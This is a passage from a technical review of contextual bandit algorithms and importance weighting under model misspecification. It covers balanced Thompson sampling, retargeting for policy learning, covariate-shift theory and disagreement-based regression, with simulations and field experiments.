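Suppose that for one student the estimated reward is 1.0 with a reminder and 0.8 without, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. LinTS draws a reward for each action and withholds the reminder when the draw without it is higher, which happens about 26% of the time. LinUCB with $\alpha=2$ compares 1.2 with a reminder to 1.4 without, so it always withholds the reminder until the estimates change. Only LinTS therefore collects records of both actions in this context while the estimates stay the same.

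### The balanced versions

Dimakopoulou and colleagues proposed balanced versions of both algorithms, called BLTS and BLUCB. These keep the rules for choosing an arm but change how the learner fits each arm's model. After each round, the learner takes four steps:

1. It computes a propensity score for each past record. BLTS does this by simulation. It repeatedly picks an earlier round at random, draws rewards from the estimates it held then, and counts how often the arm it actually took has the highest draw. LinUCB's choice in a given round is certain, so BLUCB instead fits a logistic regression that predicts past arms from past contexts.
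2. It turns each score $\hat p$ into a weight $w=1/\max(\gamma,\hat p)$. The threshold $\gamma$ limits the largest weights. With $\gamma=0.1$, no record counts more than ten times.
3. It refits each arm's ridge regression with these weights.
4. It recomputes the uncertainty of each fit and uses it in the next choice.

If $X_a$ holds the contexts in which the learner took arm $a$, $r_a$ the rewards, $W_a$ the weights on its diagonal and $\lambda$ the ridge penalty, steps 3 and 4 are

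$$B_a=X_a^\top W_aX_a+\lambda I,\qquad \hat\theta_a=B_a^{-1}X_a^\top W_a r_a,\qquad \hat V_a=B_a^{-1}\,\frac1{n_a}\sum_i w_i\,(r_i-x_i^\top\hat\theta_a)^2.$$

The published pseudocode leaves out the division by $n_a$, the number of records for the arm. The regret proof treats the sum as an average, and without the division the uncertainty would not shrink as records accumulate.

Balancing may not prolong exploration, although Dimakopoulou and colleagues expect it to because it should make the reward estimates less precise. The variance formula does not always reflect that loss of precision. For a model with only an intercept, constant noise $\sigma^2$ and no penalty, it gives a variance of about $\sigma^2/n_a$ whatever the weights, but the true variance of a weighted average is $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. In that case, the stated uncertainty widens only if the heavily weighted records fit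 badly, which can happen when the model is wrong. Estimating the uncertainty by refitting the model to resampled records, an alternative the researchers mention, would capture the extra noise.

Limiting the weights also leaves some of the skew in place, most of all in contexts where an arm is least likely to be chosen. A record with a propensity of 0.01 should get a weight of 100, but with $\gamma=0.1$ it gets 10, so its context counts for only a tenth of what it should. Kim, Kim and Paik (2021), in *Doubly Robust Thompson Sampling with Linear Payoffs*, avoid this kind of truncation because it introduces bias.

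### A misleading first batch

Dimakopoulou and colleagues tested the four algorithms in a simulation that combines an unrepresentative first batch with a choice between a right and a wrong model. Each context is a pair of numbers $(x_1,x_2)$. Let

$$q=\tfrac12(x_1+1)^2+\tfrac12(x_2+1)^2.$$

Arms 0, 1, and 2 have expected rewards of $q$, 1, and $2-q$, respectively, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Arm 2 is best where $q$ is below 1, inside a circle of radius $\sqrt2$ around the point (−1, −1), and arm 0 is best outside the circle.

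The learner starts with 50 records, with arms assigned at random and both coordinates between −1.15 and −0.85. In this square, $q$ never exceeds 0.0225. The three arms therefore appear to be worth about 0, 1 and 2, and the noise hides the curvature. A model fitted to these records ranks arm 2 highest everywhere.

In the next 10,000 contexts, each coordinate is drawn from a standard normal distribution. About 65% of these contexts fall outside the circle, where arm 2 is the wrong choice. Always choosing arm 2 would earn 0 on average, compared with 2 for always choosing arm 0 and about 2.36 for the best rule.

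The right model includes quadratic terms, and the wrong one includes only linear terms. The table shows how often each algorithm found the best assignment within the 10,000 rounds.

| Algorithm | Right model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| LinTS | 84% | 39% |
| BLTS | 92% | 58% |
| LinUCB | 51% | 29% |
| BLUCB | 79% | 30% |

LinTS occasionally tries arm 0 by chance, and BLTS gives those few records large weights. In the run that Dimakopoulou and colleagues illustrate, BLTS with the wrong model found its best assignment after 20 observations. LinUCB assigns whole regions to a single arm and took much longer to learn about arm 0. With the right model, LinUCB needed 240 observations in the illustrated run, while BLUCB needed 110.

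Balancing barely helped the deterministic rule when the model was wrong, raising its success rate from 29% to 30%. If the learner has hardly ever tried arm 0 in a region, it has few records there to weight. The logistic regression may still predict a moderate probability for arm 0, but only because it smooths across neighbouring contexts.

The largest improvement, from 51% to 79%, came when the model was correctly specified. Such a model has no lasting bias for weights to correct, so the improvement must come from faster learning while there are few records. The simulation therefore supports balancing partly for a different reason from Shimodaira's, whose theory favours unweighted fitting when the model is correct and the sample is large.

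When a learner with the wrong model succeeds, Dimakopoulou and colleagues call the result the "(constrained)" optimal assignment, because linear models cannot reproduce a circle. With unlimited data on every arm across the later contexts, the least-squares fits would be $2+x_1+x_2$ for arm 0, 1 for arm 1 and $-(x_1+x_2)$ for arm 2. The resulting policy would choose arm 2 where $x_1+x_2$ is below −1 and arm 0 elsewhere. It would earn about 2.18 per round, much more than always choosing arm 2, but would still choose the wrong arm in about 20% of contexts.

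### Three hundred classification datasets

Dimakopoulou and colleagues also ran the algorithms on 300 public classification datasets. Like Dudík and colleagues, they turned each dataset into a decision problem by treating each class as an arm. The comparison included ILOVETOCONBANDITS, an algorithm that searches directly for a good policy instead of modelling rewards.

The 2017 version of the paper counts the datasets on which each algorithm had lower cumulative regret:

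| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLTS against LinTS | 233 | 58 | 9 |
| BLUCB against LinUCB | 185 | 56 | 59 |
| BLTS against BLUCB | 191 | 92 | 17 |
| LinTS against BLUCB | 149 | 130 | 21 |
| BLTS against ILOVETOCONBANDITS | 222 | 60 | 18 |

Balancing improved both algorithms on most datasets, although LinTS without balancing still beat BLUCB slightly more often than not. Most of the datasets were small; 243 had only two classes, and 210 had at most 1,000 records. The researchers shuffled every dataset, so early contexts resembled later ones. The test therefore covers the skew that a bandit's own choices create, but not unrepresentative early contexts.

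The balanced versions also had an advantage in tuning. The researchers tried three values of $\alpha$ for each algorithm, and four values of $\gamma$ for the balanced ones. If they chose the best settings separately for each dataset, as their description suggests, they used the best of twelve results for BLTS and the best of three for LinTS. In the extreme case where settings differ only by luck, the best of twelve would beat the best of three 80% of the time, which is also the share of untied comparisons that BLTS won. An algorithm's results on one dataset are usually correlated across settings, so the real advantage from tuning was probably smaller, but win counts without margins are not enough to separate it from the benefit of balancing.

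### What the regret bounds cover

Dimakopoulou and colleagues prove upper bounds on the total regret of both balanced algorithms. With $d$ features, $K$ arms and $T$ rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$R_{\text{BLTS}}(T)=\tilde O\!\left(d\sqrt{\frac{K\,T^{1+\epsilon}}{\epsilon}}\right),\qquad R_{\text{BLUCB}}(T)=\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{TdK}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that the designer chooses. Total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round tends to zero.

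Both bounds assume that each arm's expected reward is exactly linear in the features. The proof first shows that the estimated coefficients approach the true ones, which don't exist when the model is wrong. In the simulation with linear models, even the policy fitted to unlimited data loses about 0.18 per round compared with the best rule, or roughly 1,800 over 10,000 rounds. That loss grows in proportion to $T$, so a bound of this form cannot hold against the best rule.

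The bounds essentially match those for LinTS and LinUCB, so balancing does little harm to the worst-case guarantee when the model is right. The bounds do not explain why balancing should help. For the coefficient estimates, the proof uses only the facts that the weights lie between 1 and $1/\gamma$ and do not depend on the noise in the current reward, so it would also work for many arbitrary weights in that range.

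### Arms, contexts and the "doubly robust" label

Propensity weights do not correct the mix of contexts in a bandit, just as they do not in old records. In the first version of the two-group example, every propensity is 0.5, so every weight is 2. The weighted estimate therefore stays at −0.7, and group B still goes untreated.

This problem remains if a team stops learning after the first batch, but it shrinks if the bandit keeps running and later contexts come from the target population. The first batch then becomes a steadily smaller share of the records. In the simulation, the 50 starting records make up 71% of the total after 20 rounds but only 0.5% after 10,000.

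The simulation also barely tests how an unrepresentative batch of contexts distorts a wrong model. At (−1, −1), the ideal linear fit for arm 0, $2+x_1+x_2$, predicts the true value of 0, and the ideal fits for the other two arms are also exact. The starting records therefore hardly pull the estimated fits away from the ideal ones, even when they make up most of the data. They cause problems by making the learner less likely to try arm 0. A first batch from a region where the ideal linear fit is poor would also have distorted the estimated fit, and propensity weights would not have removed the distortion.

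Dimakopoulou and colleagues call their estimation "doubly-robust" and argue that a learner with accurate propensities can obtain "unbiased estimates of the reward function for each range of values of the context" even if its reward model is badly wrong. This holds for a propensity-weighted average of the rewards within each range. But BLTS fits one weighted regression across all contexts, and when the model is wrong, that regression recovers a projection of the reward function onto the model class.

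If the regression has an intercept, the propensities are accurate, and there is no ridge penalty or limit on the weights, the projection has the right average. In the simulation, the ideal linear fit for arm 0 and the true reward both average 2 over the later contexts. But the fit predicts 2 at (0, 0), where the true value is 1, and 6 at (2, 2), where the true value is 9. The label therefore holds for an arm's average reward over the contexts seen so far, but not for the context-specific predictions that a policy uses to choose between arms.

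Kim and colleagues classify BLTS as a propensity-weighted method that uses only the contexts of chosen arms. Their version of Thompson sampling applies the doubly robust correction to every arm in every round, filling in an estimated reward for each arm the learner did not choose. To avoid truncating the propensities, it redraws when the selected arm's probability is too low.

They compared this algorithm with LinTS and BLTS in simulations with 10 or 20 arms and 20 or 30 features, over 20,000 rounds. The coefficient errors of LinTS and BLTS rose rapidly in the early rounds, while those of the new algorithm stayed stable. The new algorithm also performed better overall when there were many features. The comparison used only ten repetitions. Because the rewards were linear, it also did not test whether the method helps when the model is wrong.

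### Weighted regression in a larger comparison

Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, ran a broader comparison on more than 500 datasets. Most came from OpenML, the same public collection that Dimakopoulou and colleagues used. One of the methods was importance-weighted regression, which minimises

$$\sum_t \frac{1}{p_t(a_t)}\big(f(x_t,a_t)-\ell_t(a_t)\big)^2.$$

Here $\ell_t(a_t)$ is the loss from the chosen action and $p_t(a_t)$ is the probability of choosing it. If every action has a nonzero probability, this sum is an unbiased estimate of the squared error the learner would compute if it saw every action's loss. BLTS uses the same principle but averages and truncates the propensities.

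Bietti and colleagues tried this regression with two exploration methods. The first, $\epsilon$-greedy, usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes one at random. The second, bagging, trains several policies on resampled data and chooses among their recommendations. With each method, they compared weighted regression with two alternatives. Both alternatives estimate the loss of every action, one by propensity weighting and the other by the doubly robust formula, and then train a classifier to choose the action with the lowest estimated loss.

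Bietti and colleagues counted the datasets on which one method was significantly better than another and subtracted those on which it was significantly worse. With $\epsilon$-greedy, weighted regression had a net count of 133 against propensity weighting and 155 against the doubly robust alternative. With bagging, the net counts were 59 and 28. Both alternatives also use propensities, so these results do not show whether weighted regression beats unweighted regression. Bietti and colleagues suggest that regression may do better partly because the classification problem is harder to solve.

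RegCB, a confidence-based algorithm from *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (2018), performed best overall. It fits an unweighted regression. The paper lists weighted regression among several options but treats unweighted regression as sufficient when the model class contains the true reward function. A greedy method that always takes the action with the best prediction performed almost as well. It randomises only to break ties, so its choices otherwise have a probability of 1 and its regression is effectively unweighted too.

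Bietti and colleagues tuned the main settings on some of the datasets and tested them on 330 others, but chose the learning rate separately for each dataset. With their preferred coding of the losses, RegCB was significantly better than $\epsilon$-greedy on 68 more datasets than it was significantly worse. For the greedy method, the margin over $\epsilon$-greedy was 54 datasets. The margins over a version of bagging were 49 for RegCB and 50 for the greedy method.

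This result suggests that a bandit can perform well without weights, but it does not isolate the effect of weighting. The weighted methods also explored more, and Bietti and colleagues attribute much of their poor performance to excessive exploration. On some datasets, both RegCB and the greedy method failed while a more exploratory algorithm did well, possibly because the linear model was wrong. The datasets were also stationary, so this comparison, like the test on 300 datasets, did not include early contexts that differed from later ones.

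### A field experiment in Kenya and Nigeria

BLTS has also assigned treatments to real people. *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2022) used it to test ways to discourage people from sharing false claims about COVID-19. A chatbot on Facebook Messenger showed participants true and false posts and asked which they would share. The outcome subtracted one point for each false post a participant intended to share and added half a point for each true one.

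In the first stage, a version of BLTS assigned 4,761 people to 40 combinations of messages and labels. It updated its model in batches and kept every assignment probability above a minimum. The researchers chose BLTS because earlier simulations had shown faster learning, particularly when the outcome model was misspecified. Their own simulations, based on the first batch of participants, gave similar results.

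The average outcome was −0.445, compared with an estimated −0.456 if every combination had been equally likely. The difference of 0.011 had a standard error of 0.033, so it could easily be due to chance. To be statistically significant, it would have had to reach about 0.065. The accuracy nudge, a prompt to think about whether posts are true, improved the outcome by about that much (0.066) in the second stage. Offer-Westort and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have followed "false leads" early on, before it had enough data.

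The experiment compares adaptive with uniform assignment. LinTS assigned no participants, so the experiment offers no direct evidence on the balancing weights, and it would probably have been too small to detect their effect. In a later analysis of all 15,292 participants, *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) considered eight policies that each give everyone the same message or none. The method ruled out two of the messages after about 1,000 participants, but it took about 13,000 to rule out sending no message.

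Offer-Westort and colleagues used random forests instead of the bandit's linear model to choose messages for individual people. Random forests combine many decision trees and can fit curved relationships. A policy that chose among all the messages did about as well as giving everyone the accuracy nudge. A second policy, which the researchers had not registered in advance, chose only between the nudge and Facebook's tips for spotting false news. They estimated that it would reduce intentions to share false posts by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points for the nudge alone.

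## The case for a better model and unweighted data

In the two-group example, weighting halved the regret, but a model with a separate effect for each group eliminated it without weights. Supporters of unweighted fitting consider this typical. They argue that weights only move a wrong model's errors from some people to others, while making its estimates less precise. If the model can represent what matters for the decision, records from common contexts also help predict outcomes in rare ones, and weighting discards some of that information.

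### What unweighted fitting achieves with a correct model

Shimodaira showed that ordinary maximum likelihood is more precise than weighted fitting when the model is correct and the sample is large. This left open whether another kind of method could do better and how large the sample must be. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) address both questions for models with a fixed number of parameters in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They prove that maximum likelihood on the training data alone is minimax optimal up to a constant factor, which means that no method can reduce the worst-case error by more than that factor.

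The size of the error depends on two matrices. Let $\ell(x,y,\beta)$ be the negative log likelihood of outcome $y$ in context $x$, and let $\beta^*$ be the true parameters. The Fisher information matrices of the training (source) and target populations are

$$\mathcal I_S=\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\big[\nabla^2\ell(X,Y,\beta^*)\big],\qquad \mathcal I_T=\mathbb E_{\text{target}}\big[\nabla^2\ell(X,Y,\beta^*)\big].$$

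The second derivatives, $\nabla^2$, measure how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the truth. A sharp rise in the training population lets the data pin the parameters down, so $\mathcal I_S^{-1}/n$ approximates the variance of the estimates. In the target population, $\mathcal I_T$ measures how much a given error in the parameters costs. The extra loss in the target population is therefore of order

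$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1})}{n},$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{Tr}$, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. Once the sample is large enough, Ge and colleagues obtain an upper bound of this order for maximum likelihood, apart from a logarithmic factor, and a lower bound of the same order for every possible method.

In linear regression, suppose the $d$ training features are independent and standard normal, while in the target population they have standard deviation $\sigma$ and their mean is a distance $r$ from the training mean. The trace is $r^2+\sigma^2d$. With ten features and $\sigma=1$, increasing $r$ from 0 to 5 raises the trace from 10 to 35, so reaching the same accuracy takes 3.5 times as many records. In a logistic regression example, the trace grows like $d+r^2$.

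Skewed data therefore reduce accuracy even when the model is correct. In the two-group example with separate effects, the trace is proportional to 0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1, or about 5.6, compared with 2 for representative data. The trace grows without limit as group B's share of the training data falls to zero.

Weighting makes the error larger still. Take a model with one parameter and let $j(x)$ be the information that a record with context $x$ provides about it. Then $\mathcal I_S=\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[j]$ and $\mathcal I_T=\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[wj]$, where $w$ is the importance weight. The error of the weighted fit is of order $\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[w^2j]/\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[wj]$, divided by $n$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

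$$\big(\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[wj]\big)^2\le \mathbb E_{\text{train}}[w^2j]\;\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[j],\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\mathcal I_T}{\mathcal I_S}\le\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[w^2j]}{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[wj]}.$$

The two sides are equal only if the weights are the same for all informative records. If treatment had the same effect in groups A and B, the single-effect model would be correct, and weighting would multiply its squared error by 2.78. The difference in error grows quickly with larger shifts. For a line through the origin, with a feature centred on 0 in training and on 2 in the target population (standard deviation 1 in both), the weighted fit has about 37 times the error of the unweighted fit under the large-sample formulas. The weights in this example have no upper limit, so Ge and colleagues' guarantee for weighted fitting would not apply.

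Like Shimodaira, Ge and colleagues prove that a misspecified model may need weights to reach the best fit for the target. They bound the weighted fit's error when the weights are bounded, and they construct a misspecified problem in which no method improves on the weighted fit by more than a constant factor. They nevertheless consider the well-specified case increasingly relevant, because large modern models are expressive enough to make many problems "approximately" well-specified. They do not work out how close the approximation has to be. They also cite a proof by Ma and colleagues that unweighted fitting can be suboptimal for flexible models without a fixed number of parameters, even when those models are correct.

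### Training where past decisions varied

A policy only has to rank the actions correctly, so its designer has more freedom than the designer of a prediction model. Kallus uses this freedom to propose retargeting, which trains on whichever population makes the best policy easiest to find. Retargeting still uses weights, but the weighted data need not resemble the target population.

The justification is the lemma that a policy class containing a policy that is best in every context has the same optimum under any positive weights. To prove it, let

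$$L_\pi(x)=\max_a\mu(a\mid x)-\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(a\mid x)$$

be the reward that policy $\pi$ gives up in context $x$. It is never negative. With positive weights $w(x)$, the policy's weighted regret is $\mathbb E[w(X)L_\pi(X)]$, which is zero if $\pi$ gives up nothing in any context that occurs and positive otherwise. A policy that is best everywhere has a weighted regret of zero. If the class contains one, every policy in the class with the highest weighted value must also have zero regret, and so must also be best everywhere. The weights play no part in deciding which policies those are.

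The weights do affect how accurately the analyst can compare policies. Suppose there are two actions, 1 and 0. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that past decision-makers chose action 1 in context $x$, and let $\sigma_1^2(x)$ and $\sigma_0^2(x)$ be the variances of the outcomes under each action. For any policy that picks one action per context, the noise in its estimated advantage over a coin flip is proportional to

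$$\mathbb E\big[w(X)^2\,\kappa(X)\big],\qquad \kappa(x)=\frac{\sigma_1^2(x)}{e(x)}+\frac{\sigma_0^2(x)}{1-e(x)}.$$

If the weights must average 1, this is smallest when $w(x)\kappa(x)$ is constant, so the optimal weights are proportional to $1/\kappa(x)$. With equally noisy outcomes, they are proportional to $e(x)(1-e(x))$. A context where doctors gave the treatment half the time then counts about five times as much as one where they gave it 5% of the time. A propensity-weighted estimate also divides by the probability of the action taken, so a treated patient's final weight is proportional to $1-e(x)$, which never exceeds 1. This rules out the huge weights that ruined some of Kang and Schafer's estimates.

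Kallus tested retargeting in a simulation with two features and a linear policy class. Past decisions followed the first feature so closely that someone with a value of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, got the treatment 96% of the time. When the class contained the best policy, retargeting reduced regret roughly tenfold. When the class did not contain it, retargeting still helped in moderate samples, but in the largest samples its regret stopped falling and the ordinary doubly robust method did slightly better.

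A second test used a French experiment in which 43,977 unemployed people received either standard services or an offer of intensive counselling from a public or private agency. Kallus trained policies on a fifth of the people, after discarding many so that each type of person had mostly received one kind of offer. The outcome was whether someone found work within six months, minus the average for their programme, so giving everyone the same offer would score about zero. Over 1,440 repetitions, retargeting raised the average score from 1.14 to 1.93 for the doubly robust method and from 2.09 to 2.65 for propensity weighting.

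The direct method, which uses only the outcome model, scored −3.42 with or without retargeting. Kallus suggests that the outcome model fitted badly, even though it used gradient boosting, a flexible method. This counts against the simplest case for better models, since a flexible model fitted to the available data still produced a worse policy than offering everyone the same programme.

### When no policy in the class is best everywhere

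If the policy class is misspecified, retargeting finds the best policy for people whose past treatment varied. This is a danger in the two-group example when the groups are the same size and the propensities are 50% in A and 5% in B. Retargeting gives A 84% of the total weight, as the regression with one treatment effect did. If the policy must treat everybody or nobody, this again leads to treating nobody. If the policy may depend on group, the resulting policy correctly treats only B.

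Kallus argues that retargeting is still "a safe bet" under misspecification, because designers rarely know exactly whom a policy will serve, and poor overlap may do more harm than a slightly wrong policy class. As a compromise, the analyst can shrink the weights toward equality. In the simulation, shrinking the weights helped only minimally when the policy class was misspecified, and full retargeting worked best when the class was correct.

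Oliver Dukes and Stijn Vansteelandt gave another reason to retarget, which Kallus (2020) recounts in *Rejoinder: New Objectives for Policy Learning*. Retargeting concentrates on cases where doctors were unsure what to do, and doctors are probably right in the cases where they nearly always agree. Kallus accepts the point but notes that doctors can agree and still be wrong. In the two-group example, they withheld the treatment from 95% of group B, who would have benefited from it.

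Li, Li and Luedtke (2020), in *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)*, raise a more serious problem, which can arise even when the policy class is correct. Suppose the best policy treats everyone above some cut-off. Records close to the cut-off are the most useful for locating it, but retargeting gives them little weight if past decisions there were one-sided or the outcomes were noisy. The weighted value then hardly changes as the cut-off moves, so the learner may choose a poor cut-off. For small errors, the regret in the target population is approximately the weighted regret multiplied by the ratio of the target weight to the training weight at the cut-off. If the target weight is 1 and the training weight is 0.2, the regret in the target population is about five times the weighted regret.

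The simulations covered four settings, each with 2,000 training records and a correct policy class. The table shows average regret over 5,000 repetitions. The adjusted weights are a mixture of retargeting and equal weights that accounts for how sharply the value changes near an estimated cut-off.

| Setting | Retargeted | Equal weights | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor overlap where the choice matters | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
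| Noisy outcomes where the choice matters | 0.052 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Good overlap near the cut-off | 0.006 | 0.053 | 0.047 |
| Neither favoured | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Li and colleagues also found that the optimal weights depend on how the analyst normalizes them. In an example with two contexts, one context received ten times the weight of the other when the weights had to average 1 over the training population, but only 2.5 times when they had to average 1 over an equal mix of the contexts. Both rules seem reasonable, but they lead to different training populations.

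In the rejoinder, Kallus agrees that the shape of the value function matters but sees no general reason for it to favour equal weights. The first two settings put retargeting at a disadvantage by design, and the adjusted weights captured little of retargeting's advantage in the third. Only a version that knew the true cut-off adapted well to every setting. Kallus reran three of the settings, confirmed the pattern for retargeted and equal weights, and tried several other adjustments without finding a reliable one.

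After this exchange, retargeting looks less safe than Kallus first suggested. The analyst needs to know whether overlap is good near the best cut-off, but finding that cut-off is the purpose of the analysis. When Li and colleagues estimated the cut-off in advance, their final weights depended largely on the weights they used for that first estimate.

### Modelling only the differences between actions

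A model can be wrong about rewards and still be right about which action is better. Suppose the number of units a student finishes depends in a complicated way on age and schooling, but a reminder adds one unit for everyone. A model too simple to predict the total can still predict the effect of a reminder, which is a single number.

Carranza, Krishnamurthy and Athey (2022), in *Flexible and Efficient Contextual Bandits with Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Oracles*, build a bandit on this idea. They write the expected reward as

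$$\mu(a\mid x)=g(x,a)+h(x),$$

where $h$ is the part that does not depend on the action. Only $g$ affects the ranking of the actions. With two actions, let $A$ be 1 or 0, let $p(x)$ be the probability of action 1, and let $\tau(x)$ be the difference between the two expected rewards. The learner first makes a rough estimate $\hat m(x)$ of the average reward in each context and then chooses the $\hat\tau$ that minimises

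$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(R-\hat m(X)-(A-p(X))\,\hat\tau(X)\big)^2\Big].$$

Errors in $\hat m$ add noise but do not change which $\hat\tau$ is best, because $A-p(x)$ averages zero in every context and so is unrelated to them. This requires the learner to know $p(x)$, which a bandit does. The excess loss from a wrong estimate is

$$\mathbb E\big[p(X)(1-p(X))\,(\hat\tau(X)-\tau(X))^2\big].$$

Carranza and colleagues prove that, for a given model class, the worst-case misspecification error under this loss is no greater than under ordinary reward regression. An error that is the same for every action doesn't affect this loss, and removing such an error never increases the average squared error. Misspecification still adds a fixed amount per round to their regret guarantee, but that amount may be much smaller.

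They compared the method with a similar bandit that models rewards, using linear models with 100 features over 10,000 rounds. When rewards and effects were both linear, the two did equally well. When the effect was simple but the rewards jumped at a threshold, the reward-based bandit did little better than choosing at random, and modelling the effect noticeably improved performance. When the rewards were linear and the effect was the same in every context, modelling the effect helped only once the learner also used LASSO to drop irrelevant features. The learner then identified the simple effect quickly and explored less.

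This approach helps only if the differences are simpler than the rewards. In Qian and Murphy's example the difference is curved, and in the two-group example it varies between groups, so a model that is too simple for the difference still gives the wrong policy. The factor $p(1-p)$ matches Kallus's weights for equally noisy outcomes. If the bandit has almost stopped trying an action in a rare group, this factor is close to zero there, so a large error in that group barely affects the loss.

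### Comparing weighted and unweighted estimates

Economists face a similar choice when a survey deliberately includes a disproportionate number of people from one group. Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2013), in *What Are We Weighting For?*, distinguish between describing a population and estimating a causal effect. Weights are often essential for description. For example, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics included extra low-income households, so its unweighted data put the 1967 US poverty rate at 26%. Weighting lowered the estimate to 12%, close to the official 13%.

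Solon and colleagues discuss three reasons to weight data when estimating causal effects: to improve precision when some observations are noisier than others, to correct for selection that depends on the outcome, and to estimate an average effect when effects differ between people. They find that researchers often cite these reasons in cases where the reasons do not apply. For example, two studies of American divorce laws weighted each state by its population, and one explained that larger states should have less noisy divorce rates. Using the same data, Solon and colleagues found that the unweighted standard errors for the first eight years after a reform were about half as large as the weighted ones. People in the same state share many influences, and a larger population does not average these out.

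Weighting by population share does not generally recover the average effect either, because a regression that estimates a single effect weights people unequally, as Aronow and Samii showed. According to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary, Solon and colleagues advise researchers to study important differences in effects instead of trying to average them out.

They also recommend reporting both weighted and unweighted estimates, because the gap between them can be used to test the model. If the model is correct and selection depends only on features the model includes, both estimates converge to the same value. A gap too large to be due to chance therefore suggests that the model is misspecified or that selection depends on something other than those features.

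In the two-group example, the single-effect model gives −0.7 without weights and +0.5 with them, a gap of 1.2. With 1,000 records, the gap has a standard error of about 0.42, so a conventional test would detect the misspecification in about 80% of samples. With 100 records, the standard error is 1.33 and the test would detect it in only about 15%. An analyst with so few records could easily conclude that the model is adequate and use the unweighted estimate, which has the wrong sign.

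The test can also miss a bad model when the sample is large. In Qian and Murphy's original trial, every importance weight is 1, so the gap is exactly zero even though the model is wrong. A small gap is evidence only that the model's errors do not change the answer under those weights.

### How to tell whether a model is good enough

Unweighted fitting is the better choice if the model is accurate enough in the contexts that matter. Held-out data from the training population do not establish this, because they mostly test the common contexts. Choosing a flexible method does not ensure it either, as the job-counselling results showed.

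The bandit algorithm from Carranza and colleagues checks its total reward as it learns. It calculates a level that the total should exceed with high probability. If the total falls below that level, the algorithm stops updating and permanently returns to an earlier rule with a better guarantee. This check limits the average loss without requiring anyone to know how wrong the model is. But because it tracks the total over all contexts, repeated mistakes in a group that makes up 1% of contexts might never trigger it.

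Testing the model directly in a rare group requires many records from that group. In the two-group example, 100 members of B give an estimate of their treatment effect with a standard error of 1.0. To detect an error of 0.5 in the model's prediction for B, the analyst would want a standard error of about 0.25, which would require 1,600 members of B, or 16,000 records in total. The analyst could then estimate B's effect separately and would have little need for weights. With only 100 members of B, the analyst would have to rely on a fit that comes mostly from A and assume that the model is nearly right for B.

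## The case for robust fitting and wider exploration

Weighting works only if the analyst knows the target population, and unweighted fitting only if the model is nearly right, but often neither condition holds. A course team, for example, may not know who will enrol in three years, and it cannot check its model closely for kinds of student it has rarely seen. A third group of researchers therefore changes the fitting rule so that small flaws in the model do less damage in unforeseen populations. Others change how the learner gathers data so that the data reveal the model's mistakes.

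### How least squares amplifies a small error

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, by Philip Amortila, Tongyi Cao and Akshay Krishnamurthy, considers a slightly misspecified model class, which contains a function $\bar f$ whose predictions are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth in every context. The mean squared error of $\bar f$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon^2$ in any population. All the analyst knows about the target population is that no context is more than $C$ times as common there as in the training data.

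Least squares may not find $\bar f$. With unlimited data, it returns the function with the smallest average squared error in training. This error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ because $\bar f$ achieves that bound. The average can grow by a factor of up to $C$ in the target population, so the target error can reach $C\varepsilon^2$. The paper calls this "misspecification amplification" and proves that it can happen with only two functions to choose from.

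In this example, $C=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Training contexts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every outcome is a fair coin flip, so the right prediction is always 0.5. In the target population, all contexts fall in the lowest twentieth of the range. The first function predicts 0.6 everywhere. The second predicts just under 0.947 in the lowest twentieth and 0.5 elsewhere.

| Function | Error in the common 95% | Error in the rare 5% | Mean squared error, training | Mean squared error, target |
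|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong everywhere | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Very wrong in rare contexts | 0 | just under 0.447 | just under 0.01 | just under 0.2 |

Least squares narrowly picks the second function because its gains of 0.01 per record on 95% of the data outweigh its losses of almost 0.19 per record on the other 5%. The target error is 20 times what the first function would have given, and more data would only reinforce this choice.

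Importance weights would reverse the decision, but only if the analyst knew that the rare contexts were about to become the whole population. Two other obvious fixes do not work. Among mixtures of the two functions, an equal mixture fits the training data best, but its target error is still about 0.075. Minimising the largest error instead of the average fails when outcomes are noisy. If an outcome is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the correct prediction is 0.25, but this method would choose 0.5, because 0.5 never misses by more than 0.5, while 0.25 misses by 0.75 whenever a 1 occurs.

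### Comparing functions only where they clearly disagree

Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, which drops the small gains from the comparison. It chooses

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{g\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau\}\Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big].$$

The method compares each candidate $f$ with every rival $g$ in the class $\mathcal F$. The indicator keeps only the records on which their predictions differ by at least $\tau$, and the bracket measures how much worse $f$ fits those records than $g$ does. The method scores each candidate by its worst comparison and keeps the candidate with the best score.

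In the example, let $\tau=3\varepsilon=0.3$. The two functions differ by 0.1 in the common contexts, so the method excludes those records. They differ by about 0.35 in the rare contexts, where the first function fits much better. The second function's average loss is now about 0.0095 higher, so the method picks the first.

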